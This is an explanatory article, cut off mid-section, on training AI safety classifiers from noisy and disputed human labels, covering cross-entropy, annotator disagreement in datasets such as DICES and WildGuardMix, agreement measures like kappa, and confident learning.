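# Training safety classifiers on noisy human labels and annotator disagreement

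## Safety classifiers and the human labels they learn from

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns text to a class such as safe or unsafe. The text may be a comment under a news article, a user's request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply. Developers also call these models guardrails or moderation models. Most of them learn from a large number of texts that people, or increasingly other models, have labeled. Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs fit those labels.

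Comment moderation is the longest-standing use of safety classifiers. Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores a text on eight attributes, including toxicity, insult and threat, while OpenAI's Moderation API flags a text when its score in any harm category passes a preset threshold (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023, *BeaverTails*). A site can hide the highest-scoring comments or send them to a human moderator.

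Chatbot developers use safety classifiers to screen the user's prompt before the language model answers it, and the response before the user sees it. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) tested their classifier in this role against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safety training. The attacks' success rate fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Classifiers also need to avoid blocking harmless prompts. One that reacts to the word "kill" would block the programming question "How to kill a Python process?"

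Developers also use classifiers to clean training data, removing or relabelling whatever the classifier flags. Rao and colleagues did something similar when they built their dataset. They had GPT-4 label generated responses and moved those that did not match the type they had asked for. The next classifier trained on the data then learns any mistakes the first one made.

### From a comment to a training example

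Suppose a news site wants to detect toxic comments. It first writes a labelling policy, the instructions that tell annotators what counts as toxic. It might borrow its definition from *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), which defines toxicity as anything "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation". A reader then posts, "Anyone who believes this should not be allowed to vote."

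Five annotators read the policy and the comment. Three mark the comment toxic and two do not. The site then combines the five labels into one, a step called aggregation, using the simplest rule, majority vote. It stores the comment with the label "toxic" as a training example. Unless the site keeps the individual votes elsewhere, this comment can't be distinguished from one that all five annotators marked toxic.

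In the notation used below, x is the item (here, the comment), y is its intended label, and ỹ is its recorded label. The intended label is the one the item should have under the property that the developers want to detect, and the recorded label is the one in the dataset. Both are 1 for unsafe (here, toxic) and 0 for safe. Annotator j's own label is ỹ_j, so the five votes are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and the majority vote gives ỹ = 1. The dataset has no column for y. A senior moderator who re-reads the comment may well produce a better label, but it would still be a recorded label rather than y.

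The recorded label also depends on which annotators review the comment. If 60% of the site's annotators would call this comment toxic, and the site draws five of them at random, the chance that at least three say "toxic" is about 68%. In the other 32% of draws, the same comment enters the dataset as safe under the same policy.

### What cross-entropy training fits

A classifier usually produces a number p between 0 and 1 instead of a bare verdict, and somebody later picks the threshold above which the system acts. To set the model's parameters, developers most often minimise a quantity named cross-entropy. For one item with two possible labels it is

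loss = −[ỹ log p + (1 − ỹ) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms applies to each example. If the recorded label is "unsafe", the loss is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. If the recorded label is "safe", the loss is −log(1 − p), and the pattern reverses. Confident outputs that contradict the recorded label therefore produce a large loss. With natural logarithms, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 when the label is "unsafe" and 2.30 when it is "safe". *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) trains a small guardrail model with a version of this loss that covers several moderation tasks at once. Larger guardrails often write their verdict as text (WildGuard produces a line such as "Harmful request: yes"), but training them to predict the next word applies cross-entropy to the word "yes", so the argument below also applies to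 them.

Notice that y appears nowhere in the formula. To see what follows, imagine many items with the same text x, and let q be the fraction of them whose recorded label is "unsafe", that is, q = P(ỹ = 1 | x). The model has to give them all the same output p, because it sees the same text each time. Its average loss on them is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is zero only when p = q, and this point is the minimum because the second derivative is positive everywhere. For the voting comment under the majority rule, q and the best possible output are both 0.68. If the site had collected one label per comment instead, both would be 0.60.

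So with enough data, and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern in it, training leads to the probability that the *recorded* label is "unsafe" given the text. This is not the probability that the text is unsafe. Where an intended label exists, elementary probability connects the two:

P(ỹ = 1 | x) = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 1, x) · P(y = 1 | x) + P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0, x) · P(y = 0 | x)

Suppose a text is certainly unsafe, so that P(y = 1 | x) = 1, but its phrasing causes the labelling process to miss it 30% of the time. The ideal classifier trained on these labels outputs 0.70 for it. More data of the same sort will not help, because training teaches the classifier to predict the probability that the text is labelled unsafe, which is 0.70.

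In practice, models only approximate this ideal, although y still plays no part in the calculation. Most texts occur once in a dataset, so a model cannot estimate q separately for each of them, and its output reflects how annotators labelled texts that it represents as similar. Developers also change the loss. Zaratiana and colleagues, for example, found their model overconfident in early experiments and added a term that rewards less certain outputs, which shifts the minimum from q towards 0.5. Collecting equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples also raises q for most texts above its value in ordinary traffic.

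### Label noise and annotator disagreement

The two dissenting votes on the voting comment are a case of annotator disagreement, but they may not be errors. Annotator disagreement means that different annotators recorded different labels for the same item, whether or not anybody made a mistake. Label noise is a difference between the recorded label and the intended one. Each can occur without the other, as in the following three small cases.

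The first is a misclick. An annotator reads "I know where you live and I am coming to hurt you", judges it unsafe, and hits the wrong key, so the recorded label is noise. If four colleagues labelled the same comment correctly, the item shows disagreement and the majority vote corrects the error. If nobody else labelled it, the error enters the training set with no disagreement to reveal it.

Annotators can disagree because the rule is ambiguous. In one benchmark that Zaratiana and colleagues examined, a cyclist's post about flipping over the handlebars and bending two fingers back is labeled "unsafe". Zaratiana and colleagues think "safe" is at least as reasonable, since the writer recounts an accident and asks for nothing harmful. Two careful annotators could disagree about this post because a policy against violent or graphic content may not cover accident stories. The policy writers can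 resolve this by adding one sentence. The post then has a clear intended label, and some labels that were defensible under the old wording become noise.

Aegis, a safety dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, has a category for such items called "Needs Caution". Its developers trained two classifiers on the same annotations, one that counts the category as harmful and one that counts it as benign. When Rao and colleagues ran both on their own test prompts, the stricter classifier reached an F1 of 78.5 and the more permissive one 71.5. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 100.

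Disagreements over values are harder to resolve. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?", which its annotation marks as completely harmful. Another reader could understand both the request and the rule and still regard the request as ordinary teasing. A clearer instruction would not resolve this disagreement, because neither person has misunderstood anything. The developers can choose an answer themselves, so that y means "what our policy requires", and for some purposes that is enough. But if they care about the property in Borkan and colleagues' definition, whether a comment would make someone want to leave, the answer depends on who is reading, and there may be no single y to recover.

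Researchers have long differed on whether to treat annotator disagreement as error or as useful information. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 120 works, Xu and Jurgens (2026) describe older statistical models that assume each item has one hidden true label and treat every deviation from it as annotator error. More recent methods try to predict the spread of labels. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) take this newer approach in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, but they acknowledge that careless work, ambiguous text and missing information also produce split votes and are difficult to detect. This seems right, since a three-to-two vote looks the same in the data whatever caused it.

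The distinction also changes how to read a classifier's output. Suppose a classifier trained on individual votes returns 0.6 for a comment. If the comment has an intended label, 0.6 mixes the classifier's evidence about that label with the annotators' error rates. If annotators disagree because their values differ, 0.6 may correctly indicate that about six in ten object to the comment.

### Who labelled three widely used datasets

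Civil Comments is a collection of nearly 2 million reader comments that appeared on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to Hugging Face's *civil comments* page. Jigsaw added toxicity labels from crowd workers after the commenting platform closed. Villate-Castillo and colleagues count 8,899 annotators and at least three labels for every comment. Most comments have fewer than ten labels, though a small number have far more. The dataset stores the share of annotators who chose each attribute, so users who want a yes-or-no label have to derive it themselves. For example, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) converts the shares to majority labels. According to TensorFlow's description of the dataset, annotators did not see the comment that the writer was replying to, so they had to judge sarcastic replies without that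 context.

The number of labels per comment is also related to toxicity. When Villate-Castillo and colleagues kept only comments with ten or more annotators, about 388,000 remained, and the toxic share rose from 7.93% to 38.52%. Studies of disagreement that use only these comments therefore rely on a much more toxic sample than the full dataset.

BeaverTails consists of questions paired with a language model's answers, labelled by over 70 college-educated crowdworkers. In the smaller release, one annotator labelled each of the 30,207 pairs. The larger release has 333,963 labelled pairs, but only 99,734 are distinct, because an average of 3.34 annotators labelled each one. A developer who trains a model on these rows without merging the repeats shows it the same text several times, sometimes with opposite labels, which is nearly the situation in the derivation above.

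"Unsafe" means different things in Ji and colleagues' dataset and in WildGuard. Ji and colleagues asked annotators to judge the question and answer together, and a pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any of 14 harm categories. A pair with a dangerous question can therefore count as safe if the answer defuses the danger. WildGuard instructed annotators to judge the prompt and the response each without regard to the other.

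WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, needs more care, because later papers contradict each other about it. Zaratiana and colleagues describe the labels in its training portion as human-annotated. Ferrao and colleagues attribute the dataset's original labels to automated labellers. The original paper supports Ferrao and colleagues as far as training is concerned. Its 86,759 training items break down as follows:

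| Part of the training set | Items | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts, with or without responses | 71,879 | GPT-4, which also checked whether generated responses matched the requested type |
| Complex responses that GPT-4 wrote to order | 3,501 | Apparently the instruction itself, such as a request to write a refusal |
| Real user prompts from public chat logs | 1,888 | OpenAI's Moderation API |
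| Prompts from older, human-written datasets | 9,491 | GPT-4 |

The last row may explain the confusion. Rao and colleagues call this part "annotator-written", and people did write many of the prompts, but GPT-4 assigned the harm labels. Human annotators only audited a sample of 500 of these GPT-4 labelled items, where the majority of annotators agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of labels for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusals. The audit did not cover the real user prompts. These make up only 2% of the set, but the tool that labelled them did poorly elsewhere in the same paper, with an F1 of 25.4 on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real chatbot requests.

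In the test portion, by contrast, three annotators from the recruitment platform Prolific labelled each of the 1,725 prompt–response pairs. The majority vote became the label, and the researchers manually inspected every item where GPT-4's label differed from it.

When a model is trained on WildGuardMix with cross-entropy, its prompt-harm score approaches, for nearly all of the data, the probability that GPT-4 would label the prompt harmful. This may be close to what a human majority would say on ordinary prompts, but the gap is wider on borderline ones. Ferrao and colleagues had six university students relabel 1,275 prompts on which a trial classifier was undecided, and the students' labels matched the originals for only 72.5%. The researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate across the dataset. The students also often disagreed with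 one another on prompts like these.

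## Why annotators give different safety labels

The six students in Ferrao and colleagues' study read the same prompts but disagreed on many of them. How a developer should respond to such disagreement depends on its cause. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) sort the causes into three types. In an operational failure, an annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. In policy ambiguity, the policy's wording allows more than one reading. In value pluralism, annotators hold different views about what is harmful.

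### Mistakes, vague rules and differing values

Many safety datasets show annotators a user's prompt and a model's reply but collect only one label. If the developers want annotators to judge the reply and some judge the whole exchange instead, those annotators label a polite refusal of a vicious request "unsafe". Better annotator training and checks on finished work can reduce this operational failure. Recruitment can cause operational failures too. Zhang, Guo and colleagues note in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) that some crowd workers outside the United States claim a US location to get higher pay and then misunderstand local expressions.

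Training annotators does not help when the rule is unclear, as it was for the post about the cyclist's accident. Only the policy writers can fix this, by making the rule clearer.

When annotators disagree because their values differ, developers have to decide whose view the classifier should follow, or whether it should represent several. Training the annotators or rewording their instructions will not resolve the disagreement.

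A vague rule is often hard to tell apart from a difference in values. Suppose a site's policy bans attacks on groups, and annotators labelling the comment from the previous section, "Anyone who believes this should not be allowed to vote," split over whether people who share an opinion are a group. To clarify the wording, the policy writers must decide whether political opinion deserves the same protection as religion or ethnicity, and people who disagree about the comment will probably disagree about that too. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of a principle that a model's outputs should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification of that principle has to favour somebody's understanding of those words.

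Zhang and colleagues divide disagreement into a part that shrinks when annotators get more context, expertise or time, and a part that doesn't. A developer could test this by giving annotators the full thread and more time on a sample of disputed items. The part that shrinks matters for training because a classifier learns the probability that a hurried annotator finds a comment toxic, while its developers usually want the probability that an average reader would.

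### The DICES conversations

The reasons annotators disagree are hard to study with only three to five labels per item. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) provides far more. Its two samples come from about 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. DICES-990 has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 labels from annotators in India and the United States. DICES-350 has 350 conversations, each labelled by all 123 members of a US pool. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of these annotators in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories.

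Annotators assessed the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and policy violations such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" made that annotator's overall label "unsafe", so a dangerous instruction and a celebrity endorsement would get the same overall label.

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the 123 annotators, about 15%, for signs of poor work such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 gave 36,400 overall labels, of which just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Such screening catches careless annotators, but it misses those who diligently judge the wrong part of the conversation.

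Each conversation also has a label from a trust and safety expert, which a pool of five experts verified. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority vote on 34% of conversations. On 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and on 4% the reverse happened. The experts also write the guidelines for annotators, so they may recognise violations that other people miss, though they may also be stricter.

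The paper's own results on demographics are brief and mostly concern how much members of each group agreed with one another. On a standard reliability coefficient, Latine annotators agreed with each other more than other racial or ethnic groups did, but on two other measures, white annotators agreed most and multiracial annotators least. Only 13 multiracial annotators remained after the screening, and the rankings are weak evidence of how any group sees safety because they change with the measure.

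### Working out each annotator's rules

Asking annotators to explain every label is expensive, and people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues instead tried to infer the reasons from the labels. They fit a small, readable model, called an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's past decisions.

The method first turns every text into a list of concepts. GPT-4o listed the safety-relevant words and phrases in BeaverTails. The researchers then merged near-duplicates and grouped related terms ("bullets" and "gunpowder" became "ammunition"), which left 483 concepts. An embedding model, which represents texts as vectors to compare their meanings, marked each concept as present or absent in each text. A typical text contained about ten. The researchers kept the concepts factual because they want to learn judgements of harm from the annotator. The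 list can record that a text mentions a weapon, for example, but not whether the mention is harmful.

A simple classifier then predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts. One version is a logistic regression whose weights cannot be negative, so a concept can never lower the predicted probability that a text is unsafe. The other learns rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present, or if C is present". Both label a text safe unless the concepts in it indicate otherwise. Because every annotator's model uses the same list of concepts, the researchers can compare two annotators by listing the rules that appear in only one of their models.

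Oesterling and colleagues first tried this on five language models from the GPT-4o and Qwen families, which acted as annotators. On BeaverTails responses in the category covering drugs, weapons and banned substances, pairs of models disagreed on 10–20% of items. The researchers extrapolate that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if the BeaverTails team used different human annotators. This estimate is rough because it relies on one harm category and assumes people disagree at least as much as models do.

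The fitted models reproduced most of the labels, but less accurately than the abstract's figure of over 80% suggests. Logistic regression exceeded 80% accuracy for three of the five annotators on BeaverTails and for none on WildGuardMix, where accuracy ranged from 74% to 79%. The if-then rules also missed many unsafe labels. On BeaverTails, they identified 78% of the responses that GPT-4o-mini had marked unsafe, but only 47% of those that Qwen3-4B had marked unsafe.

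A further test used two synthetic annotators with known views. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when it played "Alice" and drugs as safe when it played "Bob", and then fitted a model to each set of labels. As expected, the features unique to Alice's model were all about drugs, and those unique to Bob's were all about weapons. This was an easy test, however, because the two policies differed over whole topics that the concept list already covered. The team also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove whatever had led the fitted model to label them unsafe. In most cases the annotator's new label matched the fitted model's new prediction, although some edits only added a disclaimer that the text was fictional.

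### What the rules showed about human annotators

For DICES-350, Oesterling and colleagues added concepts for what the user and the chatbot do, such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They then looked for rules that appeared in a model of an individual annotator's labels but not in a model of the expert labels. Some annotators marked conversations unsafe because the *user* behaved badly, even though the chatbot's reply was fine. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic.

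Oesterling and colleagues count it as an operational failure when annotators judged the user, and as policy ambiguity when they objected to the chatbot's deflections and follow-up questions. The wording of the DICES questions makes this division uncertain. According to Aroyo and colleagues, the questions ask whether "the conversation" contains harmful content, while the screen highlights the chatbot's last turn. If annotators saw similar wording, they could understandably have judged the whole conversation. Another question covers "engaging in or downplaying any controversial topic", so an annotator who flagged a chatbot's follow-up question may have been applying the rule literally.

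The comparison also covers only rules that make an annotator stricter than the experts, although the crowd's majority was usually more lenient than the experts. The study includes all 123 annotators, apparently even the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues removed, so some of the odd rules may reflect careless work.

To study groups of annotators, the researchers fitted a model to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, a user argues that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall, and the chatbot responds warmly before asking, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial annotators tended to consider this redirection unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggests tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe because it could be medical advice, while those with a high-school education or less labelled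 it safe.

Most groups had rules that identified conversations the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a classifier on the majority labels discards these objections. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to the majority's model, so that it flags whatever any group finds harmful. Since the rules can only make a text's label less safe, the resulting classifier is stricter and doesn't help groups that already find the majority too strict.

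Some of these differences between groups will be due to chance. The racial and ethnic groups in the full pool had 16 to 30 members each. Suppose two groups of 25 come from the same population, in which 40% of people would flag a given conversation. Each group then has about a 15% chance of producing an "unsafe" majority, and the two groups end up with opposite labels about 26% of the time. Oesterling and colleagues claim no causal link between identity and safety judgements and warn against using the results to predict individuals. They add that the method identifies what annotators disagree about but not why, so a person still has to judge which of the three sources a disagreement comes from.

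### How much demographics predict

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how well demographics predict an individual's labels. They trained the language model Llama 3 8B to predict the label a given annotator would assign to a text, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators across five tasks, including DICES-350. Some versions received only the text. Others also received the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, or both.

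On new texts labeled by annotators the model had already seen, demographics improved the predictions somewhat, and the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. For annotators the model had never seen, demographics gave a negligible gain over the text alone. Demographics seem to have helped mainly for people with a unique combination of attributes, which worked like an ID. The model had learned the habits of individuals (which a later section puts to use) and very little about groups.

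This evidence is limited to what one model could learn from four attributes, and other attributes or more data might give better results. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which identity mattered most when the text was about the annotator's own group, for example when LGBTQ annotators read homophobic comments. An average over many topics can hide such effects.

Groups of annotators can differ in how often they flag content even when group membership does little to predict one person's label. Suppose 45% of one group and 35% of another would flag a conversation. Over thousands of conversations, a gap like this changes how much content a classifier blocks. Yet the best guess for any single member of either group is "safe", so knowing the group does not improve the guess. Recruiting a balanced pool therefore helps developers measure such gaps, but it does not guarantee a full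 range of opinions. Xu and Jurgens cite one study in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

### Disagreement within one person

Annotators also sometimes label the same item differently at different times. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should measure how stable each annotator's labels are, as well as how much annotators agree with each other. According to Xu and Jurgens, Abercrombie and colleagues found inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. The rate for safety labels may be different.

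A little algebra shows why this matters. Suppose annotator A marks a certain comment unsafe with probability a each time she sees it, annotator B does so with probability b, and all their answers are independent. If each labels the comment twice, A contradicts herself with probability 2a(1 − a) and B contradicts himself with probability 2b(1 − b). They disagree with each other with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Subtracting the average of the two self-contradiction rates from this leaves

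(a − b)²

Suppose two annotators label an item unsafe with probabilities a and b. If a = b, they disagree with each other exactly as often as each would disagree with themselves when labeling the item twice. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, they disagree with each other 66% of the time and contradict themselves 30% of the time on average. The remaining 36 percentage points reflect a stable difference between them, whether in values or in how they read the policy. Most datasets record each annotator's label only once, so this difference can't be calculated from them. As Zhang and colleagues point out, annotators' beliefs can change between sessions, so self-contradiction is not always carelessness.

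### What happens when people look again

Some apparent disagreement disappears when annotators review it. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) asked annotators to describe what Reddit comments imply, including whom a comment targets and whether it attributes bad behaviour to them. The annotators then reviewed their disagreements on 47 of the 499 English comments, with each other's answers visible. Before the review, exact agreement ranged from 34% to 82% depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted different but equally correct answers as agreement, it was at least 72% on every question. For one comment about Turkey, one annotator had named President Erdogan as the target and another his government, and they accepted both answers.

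The review covered only comments that all the annotators agreed had a toxic implication, so the result does not extend to disputes over whether a comment is toxic, the label that most safety classifiers learn. People may also be generous when they judge their own work alongside colleagues.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) gives a reason for caution about such reviews. Its four annotators decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each choice. They later checked their own explanations and everyone else's. Many apparently legitimate differences of interpretation turned out to be errors. For 92 of 153 "neutral" labels, the peers' combined verdict exposed a problem that the annotator's own check had missed. The task is unrelated to safety, but the result suggests that developers should not rely on annotators alone to find their own mistakes.

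Moderators responsible for a community also overrule each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, from logs that end in November 2022. About one in seven decisions belonged to a disputed case, which is one where at least two moderators made opposing decisions.

The one-in-seven figure overstates disagreement between people, because Reddit's moderators include bots. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human made the final decision, usually to restore what the bot had removed. One keyword filter for racism deleted a user's joke about his own body fat because it contained the word "europoor". Only 7.8% of the sequences began and ended with a human. The paper also attributes 54% of disputed actions to cases involving only humans, which is hard to reconcile with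 the 7.8%, so the amount of purely human disagreement remains unclear. The one-in-seven figure also isn't comparable to a disagreement rate between annotators, because a second moderator does not independently review every case.

When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, but senior moderators may also just have more authority. Unclear intent also seems to contribute to disagreement. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and the text may not reveal whether somebody intended to troll. These communities had all opted into public logging and were mostly political or controversial, so the results may differ in quieter forums.

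### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

The instructions developers write affect how much annotators disagree. Developers can ask for each annotator's own judgement, as in "Would this comment make you want to leave?" Or they can ask all annotators to apply one reading, whatever their own views, as in "Mark any call to take away a group's vote as unsafe." Röttger and colleagues (2022) named these approaches descriptive and prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*.

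The wording of a question can change the same person's rating of the same item. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) had 637 annotators rate how harmful they found AI-generated images themselves and how harmful they thought others would find them. The annotators consistently gave the higher rating for others. The guidelines also influenced which images they flagged and what moral reasons they gave. In their comments, annotators raised concerns that the categories did not cover, such as distorted faces or red paint that most people would take for blood.

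Descriptive instructions let annotators record their own reactions, which suits a developer who wants to know what users find harmful. But because no answer is clearly wrong, a careless label looks the same as an unusual opinion, which makes quality control difficult. The developer also needs many annotators per item to estimate how common each view is, and the results depend on who the annotators are.

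Prescriptive instructions suit a developer who has to enforce a fixed policy. Disagreement then points to an annotator's mistake or a gap in the rules, and both can be fixed. But the rules have to anticipate difficult cases, annotators need training to apply them, and every label reflects the values of whoever wrote the policy. An annotator who sees a harm that the policy leaves out cannot record it, so that judgement is missing from the dataset.

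DICES mixes prescriptive and descriptive annotation. Aroyo and colleagues recruited annotators for their different perspectives, then asked them policy questions that experts had also answered. If the instructions were prescriptive, the 30% of conversations where the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe" are mostly errors that better training should remove. If they were descriptive, the same conversations show that the public tolerates more than the experts do. Users of BeaverTails and WildGuardMix face a similar problem because both datasets provide safe-or-unsafe labels without detailed annotation guidelines, as Oesterling and colleagues point out.

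## Measuring agreement and estimating how many labels are wrong

A developer can measure how much annotators agreed using only the recorded labels. Estimating how many of those labels are wrong requires either an assumption about the intended labels, which the dataset doesn't contain, or a second set of labels.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 1,000 comments:

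| | B: unsafe | B: safe |
|---|---|---|
| A: unsafe | 30 | 35 |
| A: safe | 35 | 900 |

They agree on 930 comments, or 93%. But each of them marked only 65 comments unsafe, and two people who each picked 65 comments at random would also agree about most of the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P_o, with the agreement P_e that would occur if both annotators kept their own rate of "unsafe" labels but handed them out at random:

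κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

In the example, P_e = 0.065 × 0.065 + 0.935 × 0.935 ≈ 0.8785, so κ = (0.93 − 0.8785) / (1 − 0.8785) ≈ 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the amount of agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less than that.

Cohen's kappa applies when the same two annotators label every item. Fleiss's kappa applies when every item has the same number of labels, possibly from different people, as is common in crowd work. Fleiss's kappa uses the same formula, but P_o is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over items. On the voting comment, which three annotators marked toxic and two did not, 4 of the 10 pairs agree. P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each label in the whole dataset.

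Krippendorff's alpha can be used when items have different numbers of labels, as they do in Civil Comments, though an item with only one label contributes nothing. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement within items and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled among the items. The developer can also weight some disagreements more heavily than others. On the four-point scale that Ferrao and colleagues' students used, for example, "completely safe" against "completely harmful" could count for more than "completely safe" against "uncertain safe". In the 1,000-comment example, all three coefficients are about 0.42 because A and B flag comments equally often and there are only two labels.

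### Why rare classes lower kappa

Of the 65 comments that A marked unsafe, B marked only 30 (46%) unsafe. The 93% agreement rate doesn't reflect this because 900 of the 930 agreements are on safe comments. If half the comments had been unsafe and the annotators had still disagreed on 70, kappa would have been 0.86.

Kappa can fall when unsafe comments become rarer, even if the annotators' error rates stay the same. Suppose two annotators each catch 90% of unsafe comments and wrongly flag 5% of safe ones, with independent mistakes. If half the comments are unsafe, the two agree 86% of the time and kappa is 0.72. If only 5% are unsafe, agreement rises to 90% but kappa falls to 0.41. This is because more than half of all "unsafe" labels are now on safe comments, and the two annotators rarely flag the same safe comment.

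For this reason, kappas from datasets with different shares of unsafe content are not directly comparable. A developer should report kappa together with how often each annotator used each label and how often one annotator's "unsafe" labels matched another's.

Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) measured agreement on Civil Comments with Krippendorff's alpha in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*. They interpret the values on a common scale that calls 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". The original crowd's toxicity labels had an alpha of only 0.136. Three pools that relabelled comments in 2022 reached 0.202 (African American annotators), 0.240 (a control group) and 0.268 (LGBTQ annotators).

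Dutta and colleagues then gave 50 of the comments to ten people experienced in subjective labelling. The four with one year's experience reached agreement of 0.400, and the six with at least five years reached 0.269. So experience did not guarantee agreement, though ten people and 50 comments are weak evidence. The researchers also chose the comments by how much earlier annotators had disagreed about them, which makes these values hard to compare with the crowd's.

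The paper also compares whole pools by measuring agreement between pairs of annotators, one from each pool. It then divides the resulting coefficient by the geometric mean of the two pools' own reliabilities. The result is near 1 when annotators differ from the other pool about as much as they differ among themselves. For the three 2022 pools it was between 0.80 and 0.84, so most of their disagreement was already present within each pool. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that demographics add little to predictions about individuals.

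### Agreement does not establish correctness

None of these coefficients uses the intended label y. Suppose that 40 of the 900 comments that A and B both marked safe contain a coded slur that neither of them knows. Both annotators mislabeled those 40 comments, but agreement is still 93% and kappa is still 0.42. Annotators who misread an instruction in the same way also agree with each other, and their kappa will be high if they are consistent enough.

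If every comment has an intended label, exactly one annotator must be wrong on each of the 70 disputed comments. At least 70 of the 2,000 labels (3.5%) are therefore wrong, but the table gives no useful maximum.

A test-retest study measures how often annotators contradict themselves, which a comparison between people can't show. The developer mixes some old items into an annotator's later work, hides the earlier answers, and calculates percentage agreement or kappa between the first and second labels. As the previous section showed, subtracting the average rate of self-contradiction from the disagreement between two people leaves their stable difference. A and B disagree on 7% of comments. If each changes their own answer on 5% when they relabel, their stable difference is only 2 percentage points, and collecting more labels per comment should settle many of the disputes. If each changes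 only 1%, the stable difference is 6 points, and more labels will mostly measure how opinion is divided among the annotators.

Annotators may remember their answers if the second session comes an hour after the first, which makes them look too consistent, but after a year their views may have changed. The sample also needs enough unsafe items, since a random 200 comments would contain only about 13 that A had marked unsafe. A high retest score, like a high kappa, doesn't prove that the labels are correct, because an annotator who misunderstands the policy can misunderstand it the same way twice.

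### How confident learning looks for wrong labels

Many datasets have only one label per item, which rules out all of these comparisons. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that needs only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probability of each class for each item.

The predictions have to be out-of-sample, meaning that each comes from a classifier that did not train on that item. A classifier that trained on a mislabelled item might memorise the wrong label and then predict it, which would make the label appear correct. In their experiments, Northcutt and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every item had a prediction.

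The method next sets each class's threshold to the average probability that the classifier gives that class on items recorded as belonging to it. Suppose 9,000 comments have the recorded label "safe" and 1,000 have the recorded label "unsafe". If the average predicted probability of "unsafe" is 0.40 on the comments recorded as unsafe, the unsafe threshold is 0.40. If the average probability of "safe" is 0.93 on those recorded as safe, the safe threshold is 0.93. The unsafe threshold is low because the classifier was trained on few unsafe comments and seldom gives that class a high probability. A comment with a 0.45 probability of being unsafe passes this threshold but would fall below a cut-off of 0.5.

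The method then guesses the intended label of every item that passes a threshold. With more than two classes an item may pass several, and the most probable one wins. Here, a comment counts as unsafe if its probability of being unsafe is at least 0.40 and as safe if that probability is at most 0.07. Comments in between count as neither. Cross-tabulating these guesses with the recorded labels gives a table that Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint. With invented counts, it might look like this:

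| Recorded label | Counted as safe | Counted as unsafe | Left out | Safe, after scaling | Unsafe, after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (9,000) | 6,840 | 360 | 1,800 | 8,550 | 450 |
| Unsafe (1,000) | 120 | 480 | 400 | 200 | 800 |

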